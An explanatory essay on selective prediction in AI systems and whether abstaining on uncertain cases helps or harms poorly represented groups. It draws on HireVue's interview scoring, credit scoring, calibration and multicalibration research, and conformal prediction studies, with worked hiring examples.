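# Should AI Systems Abstain on People from Poorly Represented Groups?

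## What does it mean for an AI system to abstain, and who is poorly represented?

Employers, hospitals and lenders use AI systems to predict whether an applicant would do well in a job, whether a scan shows a tumor, or whether a borrower will repay. Most of these systems produce an answer for everybody, but some can abstain, which means withholding a prediction and leaving the case to a person. Predictions are often least reliable for people from groups that were scarce in the training data, the past cases developers used to build the system. So although abstaining seems sensible when a prediction is likely to be wrong, it may send members of these groups through a separate process that most other people never face.

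HireVue sells employers video interviews that software can score. According to HireVue's *2025 Explainability Statement* (2025), one program transcribes the candidate's speech, a language model turns the text into numbers, and another model, which HireVue trained on human experts' ratings, uses those numbers to score competencies such as adaptability. Mistakes in the transcript carry through to the score. HireVue's *AI Readiness Guide* puts the average transcription error in English below 10% of words, but the rate can be much higher for some speakers. Bloomberg Government's *Intuit, HireVue Accused of AI Job Bias Against Deaf Woman* (2025) reported that in March 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) filed claims with state and federal agencies on behalf of a Deaf Pawnee woman. The software company Intuit had turned her down for promotion after a HireVue interview, and her feedback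 included a recommendation to practice active listening. The ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025) alleges that HireVue's software was unlikely to transcribe or score her speech accurately. It cites a study of several speech recognition systems that, on average, got half the words of deaf and hard of hearing speakers wrong.

The software can also withhold a score. An undated HireVue help page explains that a candidate whose speech is hard to transcribe may receive an "Insufficient Data Error" instead of a score that could be inaccurate. Another HireVue help page lists "very strong accent" among the common causes of unusable audio, along with background hum and low volume. After this error, a recruiter should watch the video and judge it. Employers that do not review videos have to ask the candidate to record the interview again.

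A candidate with a strong accent may get a score based on a garbled transcript, or may go through a process that other candidates avoid. It isn't clear which is worse. HireVue argues that human interviewers differ in their preferences and that even one interviewer's judgments can vary with the time of day. HireVue has a commercial interest in this argument, but if it is right, the candidates its software cannot score remain exposed to that inconsistency.

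### The vocabulary, and a rule for when to abstain

An AI system abstains when it gives no prediction for a case. Researchers also call this selective prediction or a reject option. Abstention is called deferral when the case passes to a human decision-maker. HireVue's error message is an abstention, but it is a deferral only if a recruiter then judges the video. HireVue also allows candidates to opt out of AI scoring, which is not abstention because the candidate makes the choice.

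Two numbers describe how a system that can abstain performs. Coverage is the share of cases on which it gives a prediction, and selective accuracy is its accuracy on those cases. A system that receives 200 applications, gives a prediction on 150 and is right on 135 has coverage of 75% and selective accuracy of 90%. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) defines these formally. The system computes a confidence c(x) for each person x and predicts only if c(x) is at least some threshold τ. Coverage is then the probability that c(x) ≥ τ, and selective accuracy is the probability that the prediction is correct given that c(x) ≥ τ. Calculating both for only the members of one group gives that group's coverage and selective accuracy.

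The same cut-off can be expressed as an uncertainty threshold, the level of uncertainty above which the system abstains. An operator can usually raise selective accuracy by lowering this threshold, but coverage falls. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) point out in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* that neither extreme is very useful, because a system that answers only its easiest cases is accurate but handles very few.

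The standard way to set the threshold is Chow's rule, which C. K. Chow set out as an optimum rule for rejection in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). Under this rule, a system abstains when the expected loss from an error exceeds the loss from abstaining.

Suppose that a wrong decision about an applicant costs an employer $5,000 in either direction, that a right one costs nothing, and that a human review costs $1,000. Let p be the probability that the applicant is suitable. An automatic yes is wrong with probability 1 − p and an automatic no with probability p. If the system always gives the likelier answer, its chance of error is the smaller of the two, min(p, 1 − p). Abstaining is cheaper when

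$5,000 × min(p, 1 − p) > $1,000, that is, when min(p, 1 − p) > 0.2.

The system should therefore answer yes above 0.8, answer no below 0.2 and abstain in between. For an applicant at 0.7, the expected cost of an error is $1,500, so the case goes to review. At 0.9 it is $500, and the applicant gets an automatic yes. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through the same cut-offs and notes that the exact probability beyond a cut-off doesn't affect the decision, so 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same answer. If a review cost more than $2,500, the system should never abstain, because even a random guess has an expected cost of $2,500, half the cost of an error.

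Both costs in this calculation fall on the employer. Waiting three weeks for a review also burdens the applicant, but the calculation includes that burden only if someone chooses to add it.

Chow's rule also assigns the same penalty to every review, however good or bad the reviewer is. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) proposed learning to defer, which replaces that fixed penalty with the human's expected error on each case. Training then aims to make the model and the human accurate together. For the applicant at 0.7, the model has a 30% chance of being wrong. Leaving aside the expense of the review, deferring helps if the reviewer errs on 20% of such applicants and does harm if the reviewer errs on 40%. *Predict Responsibly* gives the example of a rare, unpigmented form of melanoma that a model detects badly and a doctor detects even worse, where the model should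 predict despite its uncertainty. The same applies when the model would defer to a judge who is biased against some group. The paper also proves that the older approach is a special case of learning to defer, in which the human's error is the same on every case. Learning to defer requires data on how people actually decide, and Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, go as far as fitting the model to the particular expert who will receive its cases.

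### Two kinds of uncertainty, and calibration

A probability of 0.5 can reflect two kinds of uncertainty, which Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) illustrate with a coin and a word in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome itself. Nobody can say whether a fair coin will land heads or tails, and studying more coins will not help. Epistemic uncertainty is the kind that more data or a better model would reduce. Someone who knows no Swahili may be just as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but a dictionary settles it (it means head).

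In hiring, no model could predict whether an applicant with a familiar record will fall out with a future manager. An applicant with a degree from a university that appears nowhere in the training data raises epistemic uncertainty, which the employer could reduce by collecting more cases. The boundary between chance and epistemic uncertainty can move. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show that cases which can't be told apart on one measurement may separate clearly when a second is added, so some of what looks like chance to an employer that sees only grades might disappear with a work sample.

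The distinction matters for groups with little data because their extra uncertainty is often epistemic, and an ordinary probability score, which is a single number, may not show it. The score can be high even where the model has seen almost no data. Hüllermeier and Waegeman reproduce two photographs that an image classifier wrongly labelled "typewriter keyboard" and "stone wall", with scores of 83% and 88%.

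Chow's rule assumes that the estimated probabilities are correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that when they are not, the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and abstentions. The errors in the estimates may be larger for some people than for others, which is why calibration within a group matters. A model is calibrated within a group if the outcome occurs for a share p of the members to whom it assigns a probability of p.

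A model can meet this standard for the whole population but fail it for a group within it. Imagine 400 applicants with a score of 0.85, of whom 340 turn out to be suitable, exactly as predicted. If 360 of them belong to a large group and 40 to a small one, the 340 could include 316 people from the large group (88%) and 24 from the small one (60%). At a score of 0.85, the employer in the example above puts the expected cost of an error at $750 and skips the review, but for the small group the expected cost is actually $2,000. As Hendrickx and colleagues put it, a single threshold for everybody assumes that confidence is equally well calibrated everywhere. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) observes that developers rarely test calibration even across the whole population, let alone within groups.

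### Who is poorly represented?

A group is poorly represented when there are too few training examples for the system to make reliable predictions about it, or too few test examples for anyone to check those predictions properly. For example, if a test set contains 20 members of a group and the model is right on 15, the measured accuracy is 75%, but a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 53% to 89%, so the model might be nearly useless for the group or work well.

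Whether a group is poorly represented depends on the data, so poorly represented groups are not always the ones that the law protects. Men make up about one in a hundred breast cancer patients, so they are scarce in almost any dataset on the disease, yet few people think of men as a disadvantaged group. (Laws against sex discrimination cover men too, so singling them out could still raise a legal question.) Women, whom the same laws protect, made up 51% of the recent sample of interviews that HireVue describes in its guide. People over 40, whom US law protects from age discrimination at work, made up 15%. Some poorly represented people belong to no protected group. For example, HireVue warns on one of its help pages that the model may be unable to score answers full of technical language or industry jargon.

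A group being rare in the training data is also different from an outcome being rare, such as a diagnosis that anyone might have. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays in which the rarer of two diagnoses made up 3.2% of the training images. When set to defer about a tenth of all cases, the systems deferred between 38% and 48% of the images with the rarer diagnosis.

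Counting groups one at a time can miss the people with the least data. If 2% of a sample of 10,000 are deaf, 2% are Native American, and the two traits are independent, about four people are both, and perhaps two of those are women. The racial breakdown in HireVue's guide adds up to 100% with no entry for Native Americans, and the guide's list does not include disability. These omissions are relevant to a Deaf Pawnee woman, but they do not establish how well the software works for her.

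Often nobody has recorded which group a person belongs to. Jones and colleagues treat this as the usual case. For example, a face recognition system receives a photograph but not the person's gender, and even the developers may lack group labels for their training data. HireVue checks for unequal outcomes among a customer's candidates when the employer supplies demographic data. If an employer never asks about deafness, nobody can calculate the system's accuracy for that employer's deaf applicants.

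### Three triggers for abstention

What prompts the system to abstain matters as much as how often it does so.

In group-based abstention, the coarsest kind, the system gives no prediction because the person belongs to a named group, such as deaf applicants. The operator has to know who belongs to the group, and the system abstains on every member, including those for whom the prediction would have been right.

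Under Chow's rule, a model abstains when its uncertainty is high. Uncertainty-based abstention does not depend on group membership. Sargeant and colleagues measure uncertainty by entropy, which for a yes-or-no prediction is 0 when the probability is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 1 at 0.5. Abstaining when the probability is between 0.2 and 0.8 is equivalent to abstaining when entropy is above about 0.72.

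The remaining trigger is a person's distance from the training data. The system compares the person's features with those of past cases and abstains if too few are similar, regardless of its prediction. Hendrickx and colleagues call this novelty rejection. They distinguish it from ambiguity rejection, in which the system abstains because the model cannot recover the right answer even for familiar kinds of cases. They explain that many common classifiers learn only the boundary between yes and no and hold no information about how many training cases resemble a given person. Such a classifier can give a confident score to somebody unlike anyone in its data, so a developer generally has to add a separate check to catch that person.

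These differences matter ethically and legally. A rule that names a group treats people according to their membership in it, so an applicant can fairly object that nobody looked at her own case. A rule based on uncertainty or distance answers that objection by applying one standard to everyone, but it may still send far more of one group to review. With distance, features such as an accent or a foreign degree can also stand in for the group. HireVue's error message shows how this can happen unintentionally. Bad audio triggers the message, and the company lists a strong accent among the causes, though the software needs no record of anyone's origin.

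US discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment, called direct discrimination in the UK and EU, means treating someone worse because of a protected trait. Disparate impact, called indirect discrimination in the UK and EU, means a neutral practice that falls harder on a protected group without adequate justification. Abstention by group label could be challenged as disparate treatment if the label is a protected trait. Thresholds on uncertainty or distance are "formally neutral", in Sargeant and colleagues' words, so they are more likely to be challenged as disparate impact.

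### A hiring example in numbers

An employer uses a model to screen 1,000 job applicants, 900 from group A and 100 from group B, which is poorly represented. The employer first runs the model on everyone, then sets one uncertainty threshold for both groups and sends a recruiter the cases where the model abstains.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 900 | 100 |
| Model right, with no abstention | 810 (90%) | 75 (75%) |
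| Cases on which the model abstains at the common threshold | 90 | 40 |
| Abstained cases that the model would have got wrong | 45 | 10 |

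## Why are predictions less reliable for groups with little data, and can the system tell?

The hiring model in the example predicts correctly for 90% of group A and 75% of group B. The most obvious explanation is that the employer has too few past cases from group B, and sometimes collecting more would close the gap. But group B's records may also contain less information, a feature such as a gap in employment may mean something different for its members, or their outcomes may depend more on luck. Collecting more cases does little if the records lack information or the outcomes depend on luck, and the system's own confidence may not reveal the problem.

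### Where the extra errors come from

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split a group's expected error into three parts:

expected error = variance + bias + noise.

Imagine that a developer draws many training sets from the same population and trains one model on each. Variance is the error that comes from these models disagreeing about the same person. Bias is the error in their majority answer, compared with the best answer anyone could give from the same features. Noise is the error that even this best answer would contain. (For yes-or-no predictions the full formula also adjusts the terms, because disagreement helps where the majority is wrong.)

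Having few examples mainly raises variance. If three past employees from group B went to a particular college and two did badly, a model may give every later applicant from that college a lower score, though three different graduates could have led it to raise those scores. Collecting more cases from group B would fix this.

Predictions for a small group are biased when a feature means something different in that group than in the rest of the data. Suppose a two-year gap in employment predicts poor performance in group A but not in group B, whose members mostly took time off to care for relatives. A simple model that treats every gap the same will learn a weight that mostly fits group A, because group A supplies nine cases in ten. Adding cases in the same proportions does not remove the bias. The developer needs a more flexible model and enough cases from group B for it to learn the difference.

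Noise can arise because records contain little information about each person or because outcomes truly vary. Chen and colleagues treat noise as the effect of unmeasured variables, so an employer could reduce it by learning more about each applicant but not by adding more applicants to the data. They also prove that if two groups differ in noise, a model can have the same expected error for both only if it gets additional information or makes avoidable errors.

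*Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (2019) explains why inaccurate records can hurt a small group more even when everyone's records are equally inaccurate. Errors in a feature weaken the relationship that a model learns between that feature and the outcome, which pulls predictions toward the average for the whole population. Suppose that true skill averages 50 points in group A, which makes up 90% of the population, and 70 in group B, so the overall average is 52. If an employer's test is so inaccurate that the best-fitting line puts each prediction halfway between 52 and the test score, the average member of group A gets a prediction of 51, one point too high, and the average member of group B gets 61, nine points too low. Giving the same test to more people would not reduce these errors, but a more accurate test would.

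To estimate how much more data would help, Chen and colleagues fit a curve to each group's error. With n training cases from the group, the error is roughly αn^(−β) + δ, where α and β describe how fast the error falls as cases are added and δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. Suppose β is 0.5 and group B's 25% error is made up of 10 points from too little data and 15 points from δ. Four times as many cases from group B would reduce the error to 20%, and sixteen times as many to 17.5%, but no number of cases would bring it below 15%.

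Their own results vary by task. On 32,561 US census records, increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 records cut the gap between men and women in false negatives (high earners whom the model labelled low earners) by 40%. They projected that unlimited data would still leave gaps of about 4 percentage points in false negatives and about 8 in false positives. For predictions of book ratings, more reviews of authors of the less represented gender might remove the gap entirely. Groups with little data don't always get worse predictions, either. Among 25,879 intensive care patients, a model that predicted death in hospital had its lowest error for Hispanic patients, who made up 3.4% of the data, while White patients made up 71%.

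### Thin files in US credit scoring

Credit scoring offers unusually detailed evidence on thin records. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) tested how well a widely used credit score, VantageScore 3.0, predicts default among mortgage applicants. They linked the credit reports of 50 million anonymized US consumers to marketing data, property records and information about mortgage lenders. Nobody can observe whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the mortgage, so they checked whether applicants fell at least 90 days behind on credit cards, car loans or home-equity loans over the next two years. They inferred minority status from names and addresses, which probably put some people in the wrong group.

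The main measure of accuracy, the area under the curve (AUC), is the probability that the score ranks a random applicant who repaid above a random one who defaulted. AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for applicants in the bottom quarter by income than for everyone else.

The scoring model did not cause the gap between the groups. Blattner and Nelson built their own models from the reports of 364,979 applicants, with up to 219 variables each. Training a separate model for each group had no real effect on the gap, and neither did reweighting the data so that both groups counted equally.

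The credit files explained much more. The score's AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts on file and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14, and minority applicants were about twice as likely as other applicants to have one or two. Files with past defaults or only one kind of loan were also less informative. Blattner and Nelson sorted applicants into nine types of file. Minority and other applicants had different mixes of these types, which accounted for 0.025 of the 0.054 gap in AUC between the two groups, or 46%. The share ranged from 46% to 53% across their comparisons, though they call the calculation back-of-the-envelope.

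The rest of the gap is mostly among people who have never defaulted. Adding records of payday loans, which ordinary credit reports often miss, did not shrink it. Blattner and Nelson suspect that minority and low-income borrowers have less stable incomes, which makes a first default harder to foresee, but their evidence is only suggestive.

Their finding about the model may not carry over to smaller datasets. Their sample included about 84,000 minority applicants, which is plenty to learn from, but an employer with 100 past cases from group B could have both too few records and too little information in each. Thin files are also hard to fix, because somebody who can't get credit can't build a record of repaying it.

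### Confidence that is right only on average

An uncertainty threshold would catch the extra errors, whatever their cause, if a model's confidence fell wherever its accuracy did. The hiring example shows how confidence can fail to track accuracy. Suppose the model's confidence, meaning the probability it assigns to its own answer, is 93% for each of the 870 applicants it makes a prediction on and 58% for each of the 130 it abstains on.

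| Model's confidence | All applicants | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93% (predicts) | 810 of 870 right (93%) | 765 of 810 right (94%) | 45 of 60 right (75%) |
| 58% (abstains) | 75 of 130 right (58%) | 45 of 90 right (50%) | 30 of 40 right (75%) |

The model's confidence matches its accuracy for applicants as a whole, but it is no use to the employer for group B, where the model is right three times in four at either level of confidence. Researchers usually summarize such mismatches with the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of cases at each level of confidence. Here it is zero overall, about 2 percentage points for group A and about 18 for group B.

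Correcting the model's confidence would not make its predictions more accurate. If the model assigned an accurate 75% confidence to its prediction for everyone in group B, all 100 people would fall below the 80% threshold based on the employer's costs and would go to review.

*When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (Hansen, Devic and colleagues, 2024) found a milder form of the same pattern in real data. On a US survey of medical spending, a simple neural network had an expected calibration error of about 2 points overall and 11 points in its worst group. Part of this difference probably comes from picking the worst of many groups, since small groups produce large gaps by chance.

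Language models can lose calibration when a question merely mentions somebody's identity. *Calibrated?* (2026) added references to sexual orientation or religion to medical questions. Most models became less accurate, and their calibration worsened even where accuracy changed little. After one mention of homosexuality, GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy fell by about 3 points while its confidence barely changed, so a confidence threshold would have missed the extra errors. In other cases confidence fell, which could send too many of these questions to a doctor. Even GPT-5.1, the most robust model in the study, lost calibration. Newer models have replaced both of these GPT models, and the size of the effect may have changed.

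*The Confidence Trap* (2026) tested models on 1,488 pairs of sentences based on stereotypes of LGBTQ people, and most models were worst calibrated on sentences that mentioned lesbian and trans people. Completing a hostile sentence is very different from judging an applicant, so this is weak evidence about how reliable a model's confidence would be for lesbian or trans job seekers.

### Multicalibration

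A developer can try to correct the scores for many groups at once. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) named this goal multicalibration in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*. The developer lists groups, which can overlap, such as women, deaf people and deaf women. The model must be calibrated within every group on the list, up to some tolerance. The smaller groups matter because a model could be calibrated for group B as a whole by giving every member the group's average, which would penalize its strongest applicants. The algorithm finds a group and a score at which the predictions are off, shifts those predictions, and repeats until it finds no more violations.

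The guarantee only covers groups that make up at least a minimum share γ of the population. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that a number of cases proportional to 1/γ^(3/2) is sufficient, so lowering the minimum share from 10% to 1% multiplies that number by about 32. They acknowledge that a group may have too little data for the guarantee to be meaningful.

Another definition of the error hides even large errors in small groups. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) multiplies each group's calibration error by the group's share of the population and takes the largest result. Group B's 18 points, multiplied by its 10% share, count as 1.8, so a developer who promises a multicalibration error below 2 points has kept the promise. The error for a group that makes up 1% of applicants could never exceed that limit, because it would count as at most 1 point. Halving the tolerance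 takes roughly eight times as much data, compared with four times for ordinary calibration, although the difference disappears if the list of groups stays fixed.

In practice, the correction works best where data are plentiful. Hansen and colleagues ran multicalibration algorithms more than 40,000 times on tabular data about people. For models that were already well calibrated overall, the algorithms brought little or no improvement in the worst group on most datasets, though the gain on mortgage applications was 3 to 7 points. On the medical spending survey, which has about 10,000 records, one algorithm raised the neural network's worst-group error from about 11 points to 12 and cut its accuracy from 86.4% to 83.5%. The same algorithm reduced the worst group's error in five of six experiments on larger image and language datasets.

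According to *MCGrad* (2025), Meta uses multicalibration on hundreds of models that together make over a million predictions per second. In 24 of 27 live tests, Meta's method beat a standard correction that ignores groups. The technique is therefore practical for a company with that much data, but these results are weak evidence that it would work for an employer with 100 applicants from group B.

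### Too few people to check

The employer has to discover that a group's scores are wrong before correcting them, and this takes data too. If a model's accuracy on n people is a, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(a(1 − a)/n). For 90% accuracy on 900 people, the margin is about 2 points. For 75% accuracy on 100 people, it is about 8.5 points, so the true accuracy for group B could plausibly be anywhere from 66.5% to 83.5%.

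Checking calibration is harder because it divides the group further by confidence score. Only 60 members of group B have a confidence of 93%, which widens the margin of error to 11 points. The error in the example is still large enough to detect. But if the model had been right on 52 of the 60 (87%), the interval would have run from 78% to 95%, and the employer could not have ruled out that 93% was correct. To measure an accuracy of 75% to within 2 points, the employer would need about 1,800 members of group B in the test set, or about 18,000 applicants if the group's share stays at 10%.

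Chen and colleagues ran into this problem with the census data. Their model missed 38.8% of high-earning men, plus or minus 2.6 points, and 44.8% of high-earning women, plus or minus 6.4. Chance could account for the whole difference. In small samples, the choice of formula for calibration error also matters. When Hansen and colleagues applied one correction to a decision tree, the worst group's calibration error fell from 26 points to 16 on the usual measure, but only from 17 to 16 on a smoothed version.

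### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of answers instead of a single one, and the set should contain the truth at a chosen rate, say 90%. The developer takes past cases that the model did not train on and gives each a score, which is 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the true outcome. The cut-off is set so that about 90% of these scores are at or below it. For a new person, each possible answer is scored the same way, and the set includes every answer with a score at or below the cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.7, an answer needs a probability of at least 0.3 to be included. An applicant with a 0.8 probability of "yes" therefore gets only "yes", while an applicant with a 0.6 probability gets both "yes" and "no". An employer could treat a set with both answers as a signal to abstain.

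Specialists call the share of sets that contain the truth "coverage", but "capture rate" is a clearer name because "coverage" can be mistaken for the share of cases on which a system gives a prediction. The method guarantees the capture rate without assuming that the model's probabilities are correct, as long as new cases resemble past ones. However, the guarantee is an average over everybody, and the capture rate for a small group can be well below it.

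The closest recent evidence to hiring comes from unemployment services. Broden, Simson and Kern (2026), in *Conformal Prediction and the Many-Worlds of Fairness*, used German social-security records to predict, at the start of a spell of unemployment, whether it would last more than a year. They built 900 versions of the modelling pipeline, which differed in model type, features, and the amount and age of the training data. They set the cut-offs on 86,692 spells from 2015, aiming for a capture rate of 90%, and tested them on 89,710 spells from 2016. They measured the capture rate overall and for four subgroups defined by gender and nationality.

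| Group | Median capture rate across the 900 versions |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 91.2% |
| Women | 91.0% |
| Non-Germans | 91.1% |
| Non-German men | 92.7% |
| Non-German women | 88.6% |

The rate for non-Germans as a whole looks fine only because the men's surplus offsets the women's shortfall. The median shortfall of 1.4 points is small, but results varied far more between versions for the non-German groups than for everyone else. Broden and colleagues caused some of this variation deliberately by leaving non-Germans out of the training data in half the versions. A separate cut-off for each group could correct the rates, though whether that would be fairer is debatable.

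Models built from many decision trees gave fewer double answers than simpler models, but their capture rate for non-German women was lower. An employment agency that chose a model with few ambiguous cases to save caseworkers' time could therefore have made predictions less reliable for this group. Double answers were also generally rarer for non-German job seekers than for job seekers overall. So in many versions, a rule that abstained on double answers would have sent a smaller share of non-German women to a caseworker, even though their sets missed the true outcome more often.

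## Does abstaining when uncertain help the groups with little data?

In the hiring example, abstaining raises the model's accuracy from 88.5% on all applicants to 93.1% on those it still judges. All of the improvement is in group A, where accuracy rises from 90% to 94.4%. Group B's accuracy stays at 75%, so the gap between the groups grows from 15 points to 19.4. An employer that checked only overall accuracy would miss this and conclude that abstention was working well.

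Abstaining helps group B somewhat, because the model now makes 15 wrong decisions about its members instead of 25. But avoiding those 10 errors also means losing 30 correct predictions, and a member of group B who still gets an automatic decision is as likely as before to get a wrong one. In group A, the model avoids 45 errors and loses 45 correct predictions.

### Evidence from five datasets

Jones and colleagues found the same pattern in real data, and sometimes a worse one. They trained standard image and text models on five datasets and grouped the examples by the correct answer and an attribute that a model might wrongly rely on. In CelebA, the task is to tell whether a celebrity in a photograph is blond. Most of the blond celebrities are women, so a model can learn to treat looking male as a sign of not being blond. It then does badly on blond men, who make up less than 1% of the training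 photographs.

The "worst group" is the one with the lowest accuracy when the model answers every case.

| Dataset | Task | Worst group | Its accuracy as the model abstains more |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Is this person blond? | Blond men | Falls |
| Waterbirds | Is this a waterbird or a landbird? | Waterbirds on a land background | Rises at some thresholds, falls at others |
| CheXpert-device | Does this X-ray show fluid around the lung? | Patients with fluid but no chest tube or other device | Rises at some thresholds, falls at others |
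| CivilComments | Is this comment toxic? | Toxic comments that mention Christianity | Rises at some thresholds, falls at others |
| MultiNLI | Does one sentence follow from another, contradict it, or neither? | "Neither" pairs with a word such as "never" | Rises slowly |

Abstaining raised average accuracy on all five datasets. When the model abstained on half of all MultiNLI cases, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst. On CelebA, the more confident the model was about a blond man, the more likely it was to be wrong, so abstaining on uncertain cases raised its error rate on the blond men it still classified.

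In these experiments, Jones and colleagues measured confidence by the probability the model assigned to its own answer, which is called softmax response. They repeated the experiments with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the model several times on the same case, each time with random units switched off, and treats disagreement between the runs as uncertainty. The trends were similar and the results slightly worse.

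A group that starts with lower accuracy might gain less from any method, so Jones and colleagues compared each system with two references. The group-agnostic reference makes the same total number of right and wrong predictions as the real system but draws them at random, without regard to group. The hiring model, for instance, keeps 810 of its 885 correct predictions (92%) and 60 of its 115 wrong ones (52%). If it kept those shares in each group, it would be right about 69 members of group B and wrong about 13, an accuracy of 84%, and the gap between the groups would shrink from 15 points to 10. The "Robin Hood" reference takes its right predictions from the worst group first and its wrong ones from the best group first, which could bring both groups in the example to about 93%. Neither reference is usable in practice, because both require knowing the right answers. On all five datasets,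 the real systems did substantially worse for the worst group than even the group-agnostic reference.

Unlike group B, waterbirds are not people, and "blond men" is partly defined by the right answer, so nobody can tell in advance who belongs to the group. Accuracy for blond men is the share of them that the model recognizes as blond. Most men in the photographs aren't blond, so accuracy for men as a whole could rise while accuracy for blond men falls. Jones and colleagues also chose datasets on which earlier researchers had found models relying on misleading attributes, so their results are closer to a worst case than a typical one. But such groups can matter a great deal. Doctors commonly treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so the patients with fluid and no tube may be those nobody has diagnosed.

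### Why confident errors cause the problem

Whether abstention helps a group depends on how many of its errors the model makes confidently. Jones and colleagues analyze this with the margin of each prediction, which equals the model's confidence if the prediction is right and minus its confidence if the prediction is wrong. They define confidence as

c = ½ log(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the probability the model assigns to its answer. A coin flip (p = 0.5) has a confidence of 0. In the hiring example, p is either 58% or 93%, which gives a confidence of 0.16 or 1.29, so there are four possible margins.

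| | −1.29 (confident, wrong) | −0.16 (unsure, wrong) | +0.16 (unsure, right) | +1.29 (confident, right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 5% | 5% | 5% | 85% |
| Group B | 15% | 10% | 30% | 45% |

A system with threshold τ abstains on every case with a margin between −τ and τ. If F(m) is the share of a group's cases with a margin of at most m, the group's selective accuracy is

(1 − F(τ)) / (1 − F(τ) + F(−τ)),

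which is the right predictions that remain divided by all the predictions that remain. The employer's 80% cut-off corresponds to a τ of 0.69 and removes the two middle columns. Half of group A's removed cases were wrong, compared with 10% of the group overall, so its accuracy rises. In group B a quarter of the removed cases were wrong, exactly the rate in the whole group, so its accuracy stays the same. If fewer than a quarter had been wrong, it would have fallen. The model is confidently wrong about 15% of group B, and the employer could remove those errors only by setting the threshold so high that the model judged nobody.

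Real margins usually form a smooth curve instead of four columns. Jones and colleagues prove a general result for symmetric curves that are "left-log-concave", meaning that the logarithm of F is concave up to the mean. The normal distribution meets this condition, and so do some curves with two humps. If the group's accuracy is at least 50% without abstention, abstaining more can only raise it. If it starts below 50%, abstaining more can only lower it. With normal curves that have a standard deviation of 1, a threshold of 1 gives these results:

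| Group's average margin | Accuracy with no abstention | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 40% | 32% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 68% |
| 1 | 84% | 96% |

The first row resembles the blond men in CelebA, for whom the model was right less than half the time. In the other two rows, as in MultiNLI, both groups improve but the one that started ahead gains more. Jones and colleagues prove that when two groups' curves have the same shape (and are log-concave, as normal curves are) but one is shifted lower, the lower group never does better than it would under the group-agnostic reference. The X-ray data roughly fit this description.

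A worse-served group can match the reference only if the model is unsure about a large enough share of its members. If both groups start above 50% accuracy, the requirement is

f_others(0) / f_worst(0) ≤ error rate of others / error rate of worst group,

where f(0) is the density of cases with a confidence of zero. With error rates of 10% and 25%, the worse-served group needs at least 2.5 times as high a density of near coin flips. The required ratio grows with the initial gap, and even meeting it does not guarantee success. In simulations with mixtures of normal curves, groups rarely met it.

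### Training for equal accuracy first

If a large initial gap between groups makes abstention unfair, closing the gap before abstaining should help. Jones and colleagues tested this with group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO). Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over all cases, so a group that supplies 1% of them has little influence on the model. Group DRO instead minimizes the loss of the group with the highest loss.

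The retrained models' accuracy varied much less across groups. Abstaining then consistently improved accuracy in the worst group, at about the rate of the group-agnostic reference, although it still fell slightly short on Waterbirds and the X-rays. The margin curves of the worst group and the whole population also became similar, which the training method does not directly aim for. Two MultiNLI groups still lost accuracy when the model answered only about a fifth of all cases. By then it was answering less than 1% of the cases in those groups, and Jones and colleagues found that 17 of the 20 most confident examples were mislabeled in the dataset.

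Group DRO needs to know who belongs to which group only during training. It can work with very few examples from a group. The Waterbirds dataset had only 56 training images of waterbirds on land, but the network had already learned from a large collection of other images. A model that an employer trains from scratch on 100 past cases from group B would not have that earlier training.

### Evidence on demographic groups

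Studies that compare men with women, or one ethnic group with another, give less alarming results. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, abstain when models trained on slightly different data disagree about a person. They train 101 models, each on a random resample of the training set, and calculate self-consistency, the probability that two models picked at random agree:

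self-consistency = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1)),

where B is the number of models, B₀ of them predict "no" and B₁ predict "yes". They abstain when this is below 0.75, which with 101 models means that at least 15 disagree with the majority. Self-consistency measures variance, the kind of error that a shortage of examples mainly raises, so the method should suit groups with little data.

On one set of census records, single models were wrong about 17% of people on average. With abstention, the error rate was 8% for people who still got a prediction. It would have been close to 40% for the rest. The gap between men and women in false negative rates fell from 6.3 points to 4.1, and the system abstained more often on men, whose predictions were less consistent. On 244,107 New York mortgage records from 2017, the false negative rate fell from 10.1% to 3.3% for Hispanic or Latino applicants and from 9.4%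 to 2.2% for everyone else. The gap between the two groups rose slightly, from 0.7 points to 1.1.

Cooper and colleagues conclude that most of the unfairness measured on standard datasets disappears after accounting for arbitrary predictions. Abstention explains only part of this. On COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, the gap in false positive rates between white and non-white defendants averaged 2.1 points across single models and was 3.0 points after abstention, a difference well within the variation between runs. The average gap was already small before abstention because large gaps in opposite directions cancelled out across the single models.

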